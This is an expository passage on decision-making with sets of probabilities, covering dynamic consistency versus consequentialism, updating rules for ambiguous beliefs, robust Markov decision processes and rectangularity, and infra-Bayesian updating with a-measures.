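Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga evaluates A without considering what the agent expects to do about B. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that it will accept B if it accepts A, and 90 per cent sure that it will refuse B if it refuses A, and considers these choices independent of H. Accepting A is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5 if H is true and 6 if it is false. Refusing A is worth 1.5 if H is true and −1 if it is false. Accepting A is better either way, so E-admissibility requires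 it. If the agent has other expectations about its later choice, it may still refuse both.

Chandler also proves that at least one well-known rule for sets of probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, while the most permissive rules violate even this weaker version. He argues that Elga gives no reason to insist on the stronger one. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

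Beissner and Zierhut show that Bewley's unanimity ranking is dynamically consistent under prior-by-prior updating, and that no other updating rule guarantees this. If every updated distribution favours one plan after each possible report, then every original distribution favoured it too. In the urn problem, the unanimity ranking leaves the blue and red plans unranked both before and after the report "not green", so the agent's difficulty is not a reversal of preference.

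However, an agent can lose by moving between plans it cannot rank. Suppose it holds a bet on blue in the urn, with no report to come. It may exchange the bet for a sure 0.3, since it cannot rank the two. It may then exchange the 0.3 for the same bet on blue with every payoff reduced by 0.1, which is worth between 0.07 and 0.4. Both exchanges are permitted, but together they leave the agent worse off by 0.1 in every state.

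Bewley's inertia rule, which is to stay with the status quo, blocks both exchanges. Beissner and Zierhut note that some economists criticise the rule because it has no axiomatic foundation. Its result for Elga's bets also depends on what counts as the status quo. If the status quo is the agent's current holdings, the agent refuses A and then B, because neither bet is better than not betting under every distribution.

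Beissner and Zierhut instead treat the plan carried over from the previous date as the status quo. An agent that initially plans to refuse both bets switches to accepting both, because that is better under every distribution. Once it holds A, it cannot rank accepting B against refusing B, so it follows its plan and accepts B.

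## Updating that respects the original plan

A maxmin agent can keep its original credal set and still bet on blue after "not green" if it lets the payoff on green influence the bet. It then satisfies dynamic consistency but gives up consequentialism. It carries out the plan it valued at 2/3 without anyone binding it to do so.

### Risks already borne

Under consequentialism, an agent cuts the decision tree at the point it has reached and chooses as if the rest were the whole problem. Mark Machina argued in 1989 that this is a mistake if the agent's preferences are not separable, that is, if the value it places on a payoff in one event depends on its payoffs in others. A maxmin agent prefers the blue plan because of the payoff on green, so if it ignores that payoff after the report, it treats its preferences as separable when they are not. In *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns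 are Uncertain*, Knox (2003) likewise finds consequentialism clearly appealing under the full independence axiom but potentially very unattractive without it.

Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance. In Machina's view, a risk that an agent has already borne can still affect what it wants next, just as a meal it has already eaten can.

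In 1990, Edward McClennen defended similar behaviour, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses a plan and treats that decision as a reason to carry it out. In the urn problem, it therefore values the open choice between red and blue at 2/3, as a committed agent does, and has no reason to avoid the report.

An investor learning from past returns may believe that their order is irrelevant, so that every distribution in the credal set gives the same probability to any reordering of the same returns. Knox shows that an investor with multiple priors cannot hold such a set and also satisfy consequentialism. Consider the coins with a probability of heads between 1/3 and 2/3. Their rectangular set includes a distribution under which the first toss lands heads with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. This distribution gives heads-then-tails a probability of 4/9 and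 tails-then-heads only 1/9.

### Branches that can no longer occur

The objection to resolute choice is that the agent bets on blue because of a payoff it knows it will not receive. Another agent with the same evidence and the same two bets would choose red if green had paid it nothing.

Machina can reply that the two agents have borne different risks. This works for the mother, because she cares whether each child had a chance. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) mention health care as an area where policy makers may care about how a decision was made as well as its consequences. But if we describe the mother's outcomes more fully, giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss differs from giving it to her without one, and the mother's refusal to toss again satisfies consequentialism. In the urn problem, the payoffs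 are in utility and already include everything the agent cares about, so the reply is weak there.

McClennen's argument does not depend on such concerns. Suppose 900 agents each draw a ball from the same urn and put it back, and each wins 1 on green. If the urn holds 15 blue balls, about 450 agents draw green and 150 draw blue. If it holds 45, about 150 draw green and 450 draw blue. If all the agents follow the blue plan, about 600 win in both cases. If they all follow the red plan, about 750 win in the first case and 450 in the second. Someone who had to choose one plan for the whole group and wanted the highest guaranteed number of winners would therefore choose blue.

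An agent that has heard "not green" knows that it is not among those who drew green. If it cares about the total number of wins, it should still bet on blue. If it cares only about its own payoff, it gains nothing from the wins on green, and McClennen's argument has to rest on the value of sticking to plans in general.

### Fixing a payoff on the event that did not happen

An observer can try to infer which of two acts an agent would prefer after learning that an event E occurred by giving both acts the same payoff h outside E and asking which one the agent prefers beforehand. If the agent violates the sure-thing principle, the answer may depend on h, so an updating rule has to specify which payoff to use.

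Machina's own rule uses the payoff that the agent's plan would have given, so the agent keeps its plan whether green pays 1 or 0. Infra-Bayesian updating also tracks what the excluded event would have paid.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993) instead chooses h in advance and uses it regardless of what the agent had planned. Pires explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002) that every such rule satisfies consequentialism, because the payoff outside E is imaginary and the agent's preferences after E depend only on payoffs within E.

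Suppose that payoffs run from 0 to 1 and that an act f pays x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ in the states of E. Let A_k be the first k of these states. If h is the best payoff, 1, the states outside E come first in the ranking, and the act's Choquet value is

(1 − x₁) v(not-E) + (x₁ − x₂) v(A₁ or not-E) + … + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ) v(Aₙ₋₁ or not-E) + xₙ.

Collecting the terms in v(not-E) turns this into

v(not-E) + [1 − v(not-E)] × (the Choquet value of f under the Dempster–Shafer update).

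If h is the worst payoff, 0, the states outside E come last, and the value is

(x₁ − x₂) v(A₁) + … + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ) v(Aₙ₋₁) + xₙ v(E) = v(E) × (the Choquet value of f under the naive Bayes update).

Since v(E) and v(not-E) are the same for every act, the agent ranks acts after E as a CEU agent with the updated capacity would. In the urn, if bets on red and blue also pay 1 on green, their values are 1/2 and 2/3. Subtracting v(G) = 1/6 and dividing by 1 − v(G) = 5/6 gives 2/5 and 3/5. If they pay 0 on green, their values are 1/3 and 1/6, and dividing by v(RB) = 1/2 gives 2/3 and 1/3.

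According to Wang (2003), Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the updated preferences follow CEU again only if h is the highest or the lowest payoff. Suppose h is instead an intermediate payoff, such as 0.4 on green. A bet that pays 0.4 on blue is then worth 0.27 and the same bet on red is worth 0.2, so the agent prefers blue. But if the bets pay 1, blue is worth 0.37 and red is worth 0.4, so the agent prefers red. A CEU agent would not change its preference when both prizes grow in proportion.

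Gilboa and Schmeidler recommend that an agent that dislikes uncertainty fix the best payoff, which is the pessimistic choice. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey show for neo-additive capacities that this can distort an agent's attitude to uncertainty. The earlier agent puts weight 0.3 on the worst payoff and 0.1 on the best, and considers the three colours equally likely. After "not green", fixing the best payoff raises the weight on the worst to 0.43 and removes the weight on the best. Fixing the worst payoff removes the weight on the worst and raises the weight on the best to 0.2. Only prior-by-prior updating keeps the original ratio of three to one, with weights of 0.375 and 0.125.

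Fixing the best payoff preserves the blue plan when green pays 1, and fixing the worst preserves the red plan when green pays 0. Lapied and Kast (2005), in *Updating Choquet valuation and discounting information arrivals*, derive a rule that preserves both plans. They require an act's present value to equal the Choquet value of the values it will have after each report. This implies the Dempster–Shafer formula when green pays 1 and the naive Bayes formula when it pays 0. They accept that their rule violates consequentialism. The rule is also incomplete, because when a bet wins in some but not all states on each side of the report, the requirement gives only one equation for two unknown values.

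### Keeping the distributions that support the plan

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) proposes rules under which the agent follows maxmin both before and after the report. The rules change only which distributions the agent updates. They require the agent's chosen plan to remain optimal among the available options that give the same payoffs as the plan outside E.

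1. It takes the event E, its plan g and the options that were available when it chose g.
2. It sets aside every option that pays something different from g outside E.
3. It finds the distributions in its original credal set under which g has at least as high an expected value as each remaining option.
4. It picks one of these distributions, r, and calculates the expected value of g given E under r.
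5. It keeps r, and may also keep other distributions from the original set that give g at least that expected value given E.
6. It applies Bayes' rule to the distributions it has kept, making sure that the updated set is closed and convex.

The plan stays optimal because, of all the distributions in the updated set, r gives it the lowest expected value. Any other option is worth at most its own expected value under r, which is no higher than the plan's. Hanany and Klibanoff assume that the agent can mix its options. The game against nature then has an equilibrium, and the plan is optimal under the distribution that nature chooses, so step 3 always yields a distribution.

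When green pays 1, the agent plans to bet on blue. If the agent keeps all the distributions under which blue is at least as good as red (those with b ≥ 1/3), the probability of blue after "not green" ranges from 1/2 to 3/5. The bet on blue is then worth 1/2, the same as tossing a coin to choose between red and blue.

If no mixtures are available, the agent can keep every distribution with b ≥ 2/9. Blue and red then both have a lowest probability of 2/5, so blue is still optimal. With mixtures, this set would be too large, because the coin toss would still be worth 1/2, which is more than blue's 2/5.

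| Payoff on green | Plan | Urns kept, two bets only | Urns kept, with mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bet on blue | 20 to 45 blue balls | 30 to 45 blue balls |
| 0 | Bet on red | 15 to 45 blue balls | 15 to 30 blue balls |

When green pays 1, the rule looks like a likelihood test, because it keeps the urns that made "not green" most probable. But when green pays 0 and mixtures are available, the rule discards those same urns. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the updated set is a poor guide to the contents of the urn. Pires thinks a cautious agent should reject a distribution only if it is sure the distribution is false. Hanany and Klibanoff themselves say that, psychologically, one can regard dynamic consistency as rationalising earlier choices.

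With mixtures, an urn with 30 blue balls supports both plans, so an agent could keep only that urn whatever green pays. This stops working if the agent may also take a sure 0.55 when the ball is not green. Beforehand, the extra option doesn't affect either plan, because it is worth 0.625 against 2/3 if green pays 1, and 0.275 against 1/3 if green pays 0. After the report, the agent can keep the blue plan only if it gives blue a probability of at least 0.55, and the red plan only if it gives red at least 0.55.

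Two agents with the same evidence can jointly lose money this way. After "not green", the agent with the blue plan will sell a bet on red for any price above 0.45, and the agent with the red plan will buy one for any price below 0.55. A dealer who buys at 0.46 and sells at 0.54 gains 0.08 from them whatever the colour. Neither agent violates its own rule, but they disagree only because of what each would have won on green.

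After updating, the plan may also be optimal only in a tie with other options. Suppose green pays 1 and the agent can choose any mixture of two acts, one paying 1 on red and 2 on blue, the other paying 3 on red and 0 on blue. The best plan is the half-and-half mixture, which pays 2 on red and 1 on blue and is worth 4/3. Once the agent learns "not green", the plan is worth 1 + ρ, where ρ is the lowest updated probability of red. Another mixture pays 1.5 on both red and blue, so the plan remains optimal only if ρ is at least 1/2. The second act alone is worth 3ρ, so ρ must also be at most 1/2. At ρ = 1/2, all three options are worth 1.5, although the agent strictly preferred its plan beforehand.

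Hanany and Klibanoff use an example like this to prove that no rule of their kind can always preserve strict preferences. No such rule can preserve the agent's ranking of all available acts either. Machina's rule does preserve that ranking, but the updated preferences need not follow maxmin.

### What the agent must remember

An agent that updates prior by prior can discard its old credal set once it has the new one, but Hanany and Klibanoff's agent has to keep its original set, its plan and the options it didn't choose. It can forget what green would have paid if it remembers the rest, because the options left after step 2 all pay the same on green, so that payoff cancels out in step 3.

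The agent must remember the other options as well as the plan. In the last example, the plan to receive 2 on red and 1 on blue required ρ = 1/2. The same plan is also best when the agent chooses from the mixtures of an act paying 4/3 on red and 2 on blue with one paying 8/3 on red and 0 on blue, with green again paying 1. The agent now gains 2 on red for every 3 it gives up on blue, so the plan remains optimal only if ρ = 3/5. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule of their kind can ignore the available options altogether. Such a rule can ignore an option that another option beats within E, provided that both pay the same as the plan outside E.

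The agent can forget its plan if it remembers its original set of distributions and all its options, because it can then work out again which plans were optimal. Hanany and Klibanoff construct a rule that needs only this information, but the rule must support every plan that was tied for best. In one of their examples, this leaves the agent with a single distribution after updating, though it could have kept a range of distributions if it had to support only one of the two tied plans.

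The agent needs none of this memory if the credal set is rectangular for the report. Keeping as many distributions as possible then gives the same result as prior-by-prior updating, and the agent also satisfies consequentialism.

### Which property people give up

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested both properties with 157 subjects in Rotterdam in 2018. A bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each set had 33 red, M blue and 67 − M yellow cards. Another participant had secretly chosen M. Each subject picked one colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of 10 euros. The experimenters then revealed which it was, and the subject chose a colour again.

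Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones is a hedge that wins with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever M is. Betting on red for both wins with 66. Once subjects know that the card is odd, a bet on blue wins with an unknown number of the 100 odd cards, while a bet on red wins with 33. An ambiguity-averse subject who chose the hedge must then either stay with blue, as dynamic consistency requires, or switch to red, as consequentialism requires. To test consequentialism, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared subjects' choice after learning that the card was odd with their bet on a separate bag of 100 unnumbered cards. Bets on that bag also showed which subjects were averse to ambiguity.

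Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47 per cent violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated consequentialism. The clearest evidence comes from the 22 who chose the hedge, of whom 17 switched to red after the report and only 4 kept to their plan.

Across all subjects, 66 per cent satisfied dynamic consistency and 73 per cent satisfied consequentialism. The figure for dynamic consistency is probably too high, because 43 subjects bet on red for both odd and even cards, although the hedge had one more winning card. Those who chose red again after the report count as dynamically consistent, but they had no hedge to abandon. Without them, the share falls to 39 per cent overall and 18 per cent among the ambiguity-averse. These figures are close to the 32 and 14.5 per cent that Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort found in their earlier experiment, where subjects only imagined receiving the report.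 There, too, 73 per cent satisfied consequentialism.

The incentives were weak, since choosing red over the hedge cost only 5 cents in expected winnings. The test of consequentialism also assumes that subjects regarded the two bags as alike, although different participants had filled them. More seriously for the debate about resolute choice, subjects did not know when they first chose that they would hear a report and choose again, so they had no occasion to resolve to keep to their plan or to predict that they would abandon it. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest telling subjects about the second choice in advance, which would help distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute planners.

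## Planning with a set of transition models

An agent that acts for thousands of steps cannot draw a tree of every possible history. Planning algorithms usually model its environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process allows several candidates for these probabilities. The standard solution method works backwards, as an agent with a rectangular set of priors does, and is reliable only when the set of candidates has a similar shape.

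### Robust Markov decision processes

Here, a state is the agent's current situation, which it observes, rather than a complete description of the world. A transition model P gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A robust Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions, a reward r(s, a, s′) for each transition, a discount factor γ below 1, a distribution over starting states, and a set U of transition models.

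A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history. It is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state. Its return under P is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

and the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return:

max min R(π, P), over all policies π and then over all P in U.

Robust planning applies maxmin to whole policies, treating each transition model as a world model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes how such sets of models arise from data, for example by allowing each estimated probability a margin of error. If the set contains the true model with probability 0.95, the chosen policy earns at least its worst-case return over the set with at least that probability.

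### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

A set of transition models is *state-wise rectangular* (s-rectangular) if it is a product with one factor per state, so the probabilities for leaving one state don't restrict those for leaving another. It is *state-action-wise rectangular* (sa-rectangular) if it is a product with one factor per state-action pair, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state don't restrict each other either.

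Let U_s be the set of possible transition probabilities out of state s. The robust Bellman equation defines the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

v(s) = max min Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where the maximum is over the action probabilities in s and the minimum is over P in U_s. If the set is sa-rectangular, the agent can find the worst case for each action separately and take the best action:

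v(s) = max_a min Σ_s′ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)], over all p in U_{s,a}.

Robust value iteration starts with any values, such as 0 for every state, and repeatedly replaces them with the right-hand side of the equation. Each step multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

In one example, a machine is either working or broken, and γ = 0.9. While it works, running it fast gives a reward of 4 and breaks it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. Running it gently gives a reward of 3 and breaks it with probability 0.1. A broken machine gives no reward, and each attempt to repair it succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9.

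| Step | Run fast | Run gently | Value if working | Value if broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 6.24 | 6.24 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.62 | 8.22 | 8.22 | 3.62 |
| Limit | 25.09 | 25.78 | 25.78 | 21.09 |

In the first step, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent prefers to run fast. In the second step, a working machine has value 4 and a broken one has value 0. The worst case for running fast is a breakage probability of 0.5, which gives 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 5.8. Running gently gives 3 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 6.24, so the agent prefers to run gently in this step and every later one.

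Grand-Clément shows that if the set is compact (closed and bounded), convex and s-rectangular, the solution of the equation is the best worst-case return, and some stationary policy achieves it from every starting distribution. That policy may have to randomise, because in each state nature chooses the transition probabilities for all the actions together. If the set is sa-rectangular, the result holds without convexity, and the policy need not randomise.

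### A policy that learns from the first transition

Convexity matters for state-wise rectangular sets because without it the agent may gain by learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent does not know which is which. Both states lead back to the start, and the agent receives 1 each time it leaves the good state. There are only two possible models, and the true one never changes.

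An agent that always chose correctly would earn γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²), or 4.74 at γ = 0.9. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin at every visit and earns half of that, 2.37. But one transition reveals which model is true. An agent that tosses a coin once and then always takes the action it knows to be right earns

γ(1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)) = 4.29.

The set in this example is s-rectangular, since the models differ only in the transitions out of one state. It is not convex, because an equal mixture of the two models gives a third, in which either action reaches the good state with probability 1/2. Under this third model, the first transition does not help, and no policy earns more than 2.37.

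Adding mixtures of transition probabilities here lowers a policy's worst return, although adding mixtures to a credal set did not change an act's lowest expected value. This is because a mixture of transition probabilities in effect draws a new model at every visit, whereas a mixture of the two distributions over histories keeps the same model throughout.

What the agent can guarantee therefore depends on when nature chooses, even though the two models stay the same.

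| Nature's choice between the two models | Best guaranteed return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Once, before the start | 4.29 |
| At every visit, before the agent acts | 2.37 |
| At every visit, after seeing the action | 0 |

The last two rows are instances of a general result that Grand-Clément proves. If nature can choose again each time it sees the current state, any set U is equivalent to its rectangular hull, which he calls its rectangular extension. The extension is state-wise if nature moves before the agent acts and state-action-wise if it moves afterwards. A stationary policy is then optimal, and the agent gains nothing by learning, because what it learns about one visit to a state need not hold at the next.

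### Planning before and after learning the start

When a single unknown parameter governs transitions in two states, the best action in one of them can depend on when the agent plans. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has an unknown probability p between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, and the expected rewards are as follows.

| Starting state | First action | Second action |
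|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − p | −1 |
| B | 0 | 2p − 1 |

In A, the first action is always at least as good as the second. Suppose the agent learns it is starting in B. It could lose 1 by taking the second action, if p is 0, so it takes the first action and gets 0.

Now suppose that the agent must plan before learning where it starts, and that A and B are equally likely. If it takes the first action in both states, its expected reward is (1 − p)/2, which could be 0. If it instead tosses a fair coin between the actions in B, its expected reward is

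½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = 1/4,

whatever p is. A low p hurts it in B but helps it in A, so the coin toss is a hedge. Once the agent learns that it is in B, the toss has a worst-case expected reward of −1/2, and the agent wants to take the first action instead.

This is the same reversal as in the urn example, now in a planning problem. The reward in A plays the same role as the payoff on green, and learning the starting state removes it. No single policy is optimal both for an agent that may start in either state and for one that knows it starts in B. An algorithm that assigns each state one best action, or one best mixture of actions, therefore cannot solve the problem for every starting distribution.

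The state-wise rectangular extension removes the conflict by allowing a different p in each state. The worst case can then combine p = 1 in A with p = 0 in B, so the agent chooses the first action for both states, both before and after it learns which state it is in. The return it is guaranteed before learning the state falls from 1/4 to 0, even though it knows that p is the same in both states.

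### Why evaluating a policy can be hard

For a stationary policy and a rectangular set, finding the worst model is an ordinary planning problem for nature. Its actions in each state are the transition probabilities it may choose there, and its goal is to minimise the agent's return. It can solve this problem one state at a time.

If the set links the transition probabilities of different states, even this task can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip on a network of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once.

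1. Each town is a state, and the agent has only one action, so there is nothing for it to decide. It receives 1 whenever it is in its starting town.
2. Nature chooses transition probabilities along the roads, with the restriction that the probabilities of entering each town from all the towns must also sum to 1.
3. With n towns, this restriction keeps the expected time between visits to the starting town to n steps at most. The agent's return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ).
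4. Nature can hold the return down to exactly that amount only if the agent comes back after exactly n steps every time. This is possible if and only if the network has the required round trip.

Anyone who could always compute the worst return quickly could therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. The set in this proof is convex and has a simple description, so the difficulty comes from the restriction in step 2, which connects nature's choices in different towns.

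### In what sense rectangularity is necessary

Particular problems with linked states can still be easy. Grand-Clément's necessity results concern sets for which the Bellman equation works whatever the rewards. The convex hull of a set consists of its members and all their mixtures. For a compact set, he proves that the equation gives the correct maxmin return over the convex hull, for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions, if and only if the hull is s-rectangular.

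The proof of necessity needs only problems with γ = 0. The equation evaluates each state against the worst model for that state. If the agent may start in any state, the result is correct only if a single model is the worst in every state. If the hull is not rectangular, some combination of its state-by-state parts lies outside it, and one can choose payoffs that make this combination worse than every model in the hull. The equation then uses the combination's value, which is too low.

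A second theorem is about policies instead of values. When there are at least two states and two actions, and the set of transition models is compact and convex, every choice of rewards and discount factor has a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution if and only if the set is s-rectangular. This holds even if policies may use the whole history. If the policy must be deterministic, the condition is stricter, and the convex hull of the set must be sa-rectangular.

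Epstein and Schneider's theorem has a similar form, because it requires dynamic consistency for all acts on a given tree. A designer who knows the rewards may not need consistency for all acts. Grand-Clément notes that several non-rectangular sets keep useful properties if the reward does not depend on the next state.

### The price of independent worst cases

Suppose the owner does not know whether the machine's parts are a cheap type that breaks often but is easy to replace. A number q between 0 and 1 describes the parts. Running fast breaks the machine with probability 0.1 + 0.4q, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.4q. Each probability has the same range as before, but a higher chance of breakdown now implies a higher chance of successful repair.

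If the machine is working at the start, always running it fast has a worst-case return of 26.76, at q = 1, and always running it gently has a worst-case return of 25.78, at q = 0. The agent should therefore run it fast. Robust value iteration still recommends running it gently, because it combines the breakage rate at q = 1 with the repair rate at q = 0. Its guarantee is valid, but it protects the agent against a combination of rates that no single value of q produces.

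The loss can grow with the number of states. If a designer estimates the transitions from 100 states independently and wants all the estimates to be within their margins with probability 0.95, each must be within its margin with probability about 0.9995. The rectangular set then includes a model in which the transitions from all 100 states are the worst their margins allow. A limit on the total error could exclude that model, but the error allowed at one state would then depend on the errors at the others.

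Rectangular planning also gives the agent no reason to learn. In the two-action example with every mixture allowed, suppose the right action reaches the good state with a fixed probability of 0.9 and the wrong one with 0.1. An agent that tosses a coin at every visit earns 2.37. One that tosses a coin only once, then repeats its first action if that action reached the good state and switches otherwise, earns 3.60. The second policy does at least as well under every fixed model, and the two tie only when both actions succeed half the time. But maxmin ranks the policies equally, because only that case counts in its ranking. A designer could break such ties in favour of the policy that learns. If what the agent learns in one state also bears on others, that connection is lost in a rectangular set.

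Rectangularity is easier to justify when conditions change independently from one visit to the next, or when states have little in common. In a fixed environment whose parts obey the same laws, the main reason to assume it is that it makes computation easier.

### Sets that are partly rectangular

Some links between states do no harm to the Bellman equation. Grand-Clément identifies three classes of non-rectangular sets that remain tractable under further assumptions. In an *r-rectangular* set, every transition distribution is a known weighted average of r unknown distributions, or factors, which many states may share. Nature chooses each factor independently:

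P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i c_i(s, a) w_i(s′).

If rewards do not depend on the next state, the unknown part of an action's value is a weighted sum of the terms Σ_s′ w_i(s′) v(s′). The weights c_i are never negative, so the factor w_i that minimises each term is the worst one for every state and action. The Bellman equation therefore remains correct. For example, if storms slow every delivery route, more storms are worse in every state, so a shared storm probability causes no conflict. In the machine example, the worst q differs between states, so this method does not help.

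In the second class, called "lightning does not strike twice", only a limited number of states can depart from their estimated transition probabilities. If the agent visits each state at most once and can see when a departure has occurred, it can add the number of departures still available to its description of the current state and work backwards as before. A *k-rectangular* set generalises this idea. Whatever nature has already chosen in some states, at most k sets of choices can remain for the others, so the agent only has to keep track of which one applies.

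### Searching without a Bellman equation

Policy-gradient methods can, in principle, handle more general links. They repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that improves its return, while an inner loop searches for the model that is worst for the current policy. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) extends these methods to systems that follow differential equations and reviews work on non-rectangular sets. According to that review, Li and colleagues showed in 2026 that one policy-gradient algorithm for such sets still converges, with an extra factor in its rate.

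These guarantees rely on the inner loop coming close to the worst model each time, a task that can be NP-hard when states are linked. Veeravalli and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues that challenges a common assumption in convergence proofs, roughly that a policy must be close to the best if no small change can improve it. The assumption may hold under further conditions, such as a unique worst model. Veeravalli and colleagues note that their own proof may also need rectangularity.

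### Long-run averages

Discounting makes rewards in the distant future almost irrelevant. But when an agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited time, a tiny transition probability can decide the outcome. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a state with no reward that leads, with probability ε at each step, to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. The long-run average is 1 for every positive ε and 0 if ε is 0. Whether the set of models includes ε = 0 therefore matters more than how wide the set is.

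The long-run average can also depend on where the agent starts. For compact sa-rectangular sets, Wang and Atia build on earlier results to show that one deterministic stationary policy is nevertheless optimal from every start, even if nature reacts to the whole history. Their version of the Bellman equation has two parts. Let g(s) be the long-run average from state s, and let h(s) be a correction for temporary gains and losses. The first equation is

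g(s) = max_a min Σ_s′ p(s′) g(s′), over all p in U_{s,a}.

The second considers only the actions and transition probabilities that are optimal in the first, for the agent and for nature respectively:

g(s) + h(s) = max_a min [r(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′) h(s′)].

The order matters because, over a long enough period, any difference in the average outweighs a temporary gain. Wang and Atia prove that any finite solution gives the correct averages and an optimal policy. Some compact sets have no finite solution, but one exists when the transition probabilities for each state and action form a polytope, a set with finitely many corners.

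## Infra-Bayesian updating

Robust planning keeps plans stable by letting nature choose separately in each state, even when the agent knows the states are linked. Infra-Bayesianism instead keeps the agent's set of world models and changes how the agent updates it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, introduced the theory in 2020 for agents that learn by acting in an environment too complex for them to describe exactly.

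In its simplest form, a hypothesis in this theory is a credal set, which amounts to a claim about one property of the environment. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gives the example of an environment that produces an endless sequence of bits. The hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 is the set of all distributions under which this is certain. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could produce. A Bayesian who averages over the set gets a single distribution, and so also makes definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits, which may be badly wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent instead has a prior over many such sets. If the environment has one of the properties, the agent can learn this and use it.

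Kosoy and Appel began with credal sets and the maxmin rule, and encountered the same preference reversal as in the urn example. An agent can avoid this reversal by choosing a complete policy in advance and never updating. To update and still act in agreement with that policy, it has to store more than a set of distributions.

### A-measures and infradistributions

An a-measure (short for "affine measure") is a pair (λp, c), where p is a probability distribution, λ is a non-negative scale and c is a non-negative constant. It gives an act f the value

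λE_p(f) + c.

An ordinary distribution is the case with λ = 1 and c = 0. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the agent values an act by the worst of them:

V(f) = min [λE_p(f) + c], over all (λp, c) in the set.

Payoffs run from 0 to 1. The set is closed and convex, for the same reasons that credal sets are. It is also normalised, meaning that an act with payoff 0 in every state has value 0 and an act with payoff 1 in every state has value 1. Every credal set meets these conditions. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that Kosoy and Appel now recommend, uses only credal sets for most of its length and introduces more general objects in its fifth part.

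Different sets of a-measures can give every act the same value, and the theory treats such sets as one infradistribution, so one can also work directly with the function V. If an act pays at least as much as another in every state, V gives it at least as high a value. V is also concave, meaning that a mixture of two acts is worth at least the average of their values. It can be worth more because one act may hedge the other. For a single probability distribution, the mixture is worth exactly the average. Kosoy finds this description more elegant than the one with scales and constants.

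### Mixing hypotheses and uniting them

An agent can combine several hypotheses in two ways, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, keep strictly apart. If it can give the hypotheses weights, it mixes them. It takes one a-measure from each set, averages them by weight, and does this for every possible selection. The value of an act is then the weighted average of its values under the separate hypotheses:

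V(f) = Σ w_i V_i(f).

If it has no basis for weights, it unites the sets, and the value of an act is the lowest of the V_i(f).

Suppose that under one hypothesis the urn holds between 15 and 45 blue balls, and under another it holds exactly 30. A bet on blue is worth 1/6 under the first and 1/3 under the second. Under a mixture with equal weights, the bet is worth 1/4. Under the union, it is worth 1/6, because the range from 15 to 45 already includes 30 and so including the second hypothesis doesn't change the union.

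### How the update works

Suppose the agent learns that an event E has occurred. Let g be the payoffs its plan would have given if E had not occurred. The agent then updates as follows.

1. *Restrict.* It removes the probability that each a-measure gives to states outside E, without scaling the rest back up to 1.
2. *Carry over.* It adds to each constant the value that the a-measure expected from the excluded states, which is λ Σ p(ω) g(ω), summing over the states outside E.
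3. *Rescale.* It subtracts one number from all the constants, and then divides all the scales and constants by another, so that an act paying 0 throughout E is worth 0 and an act paying 1 throughout E is worth 1.

After the first step, the scale of each a-measure reflects how well that a-measure predicted the observation. If one distribution gave E a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, their scales are now 0.5 and 0.01, a difference that prior-by-prior updating discards.

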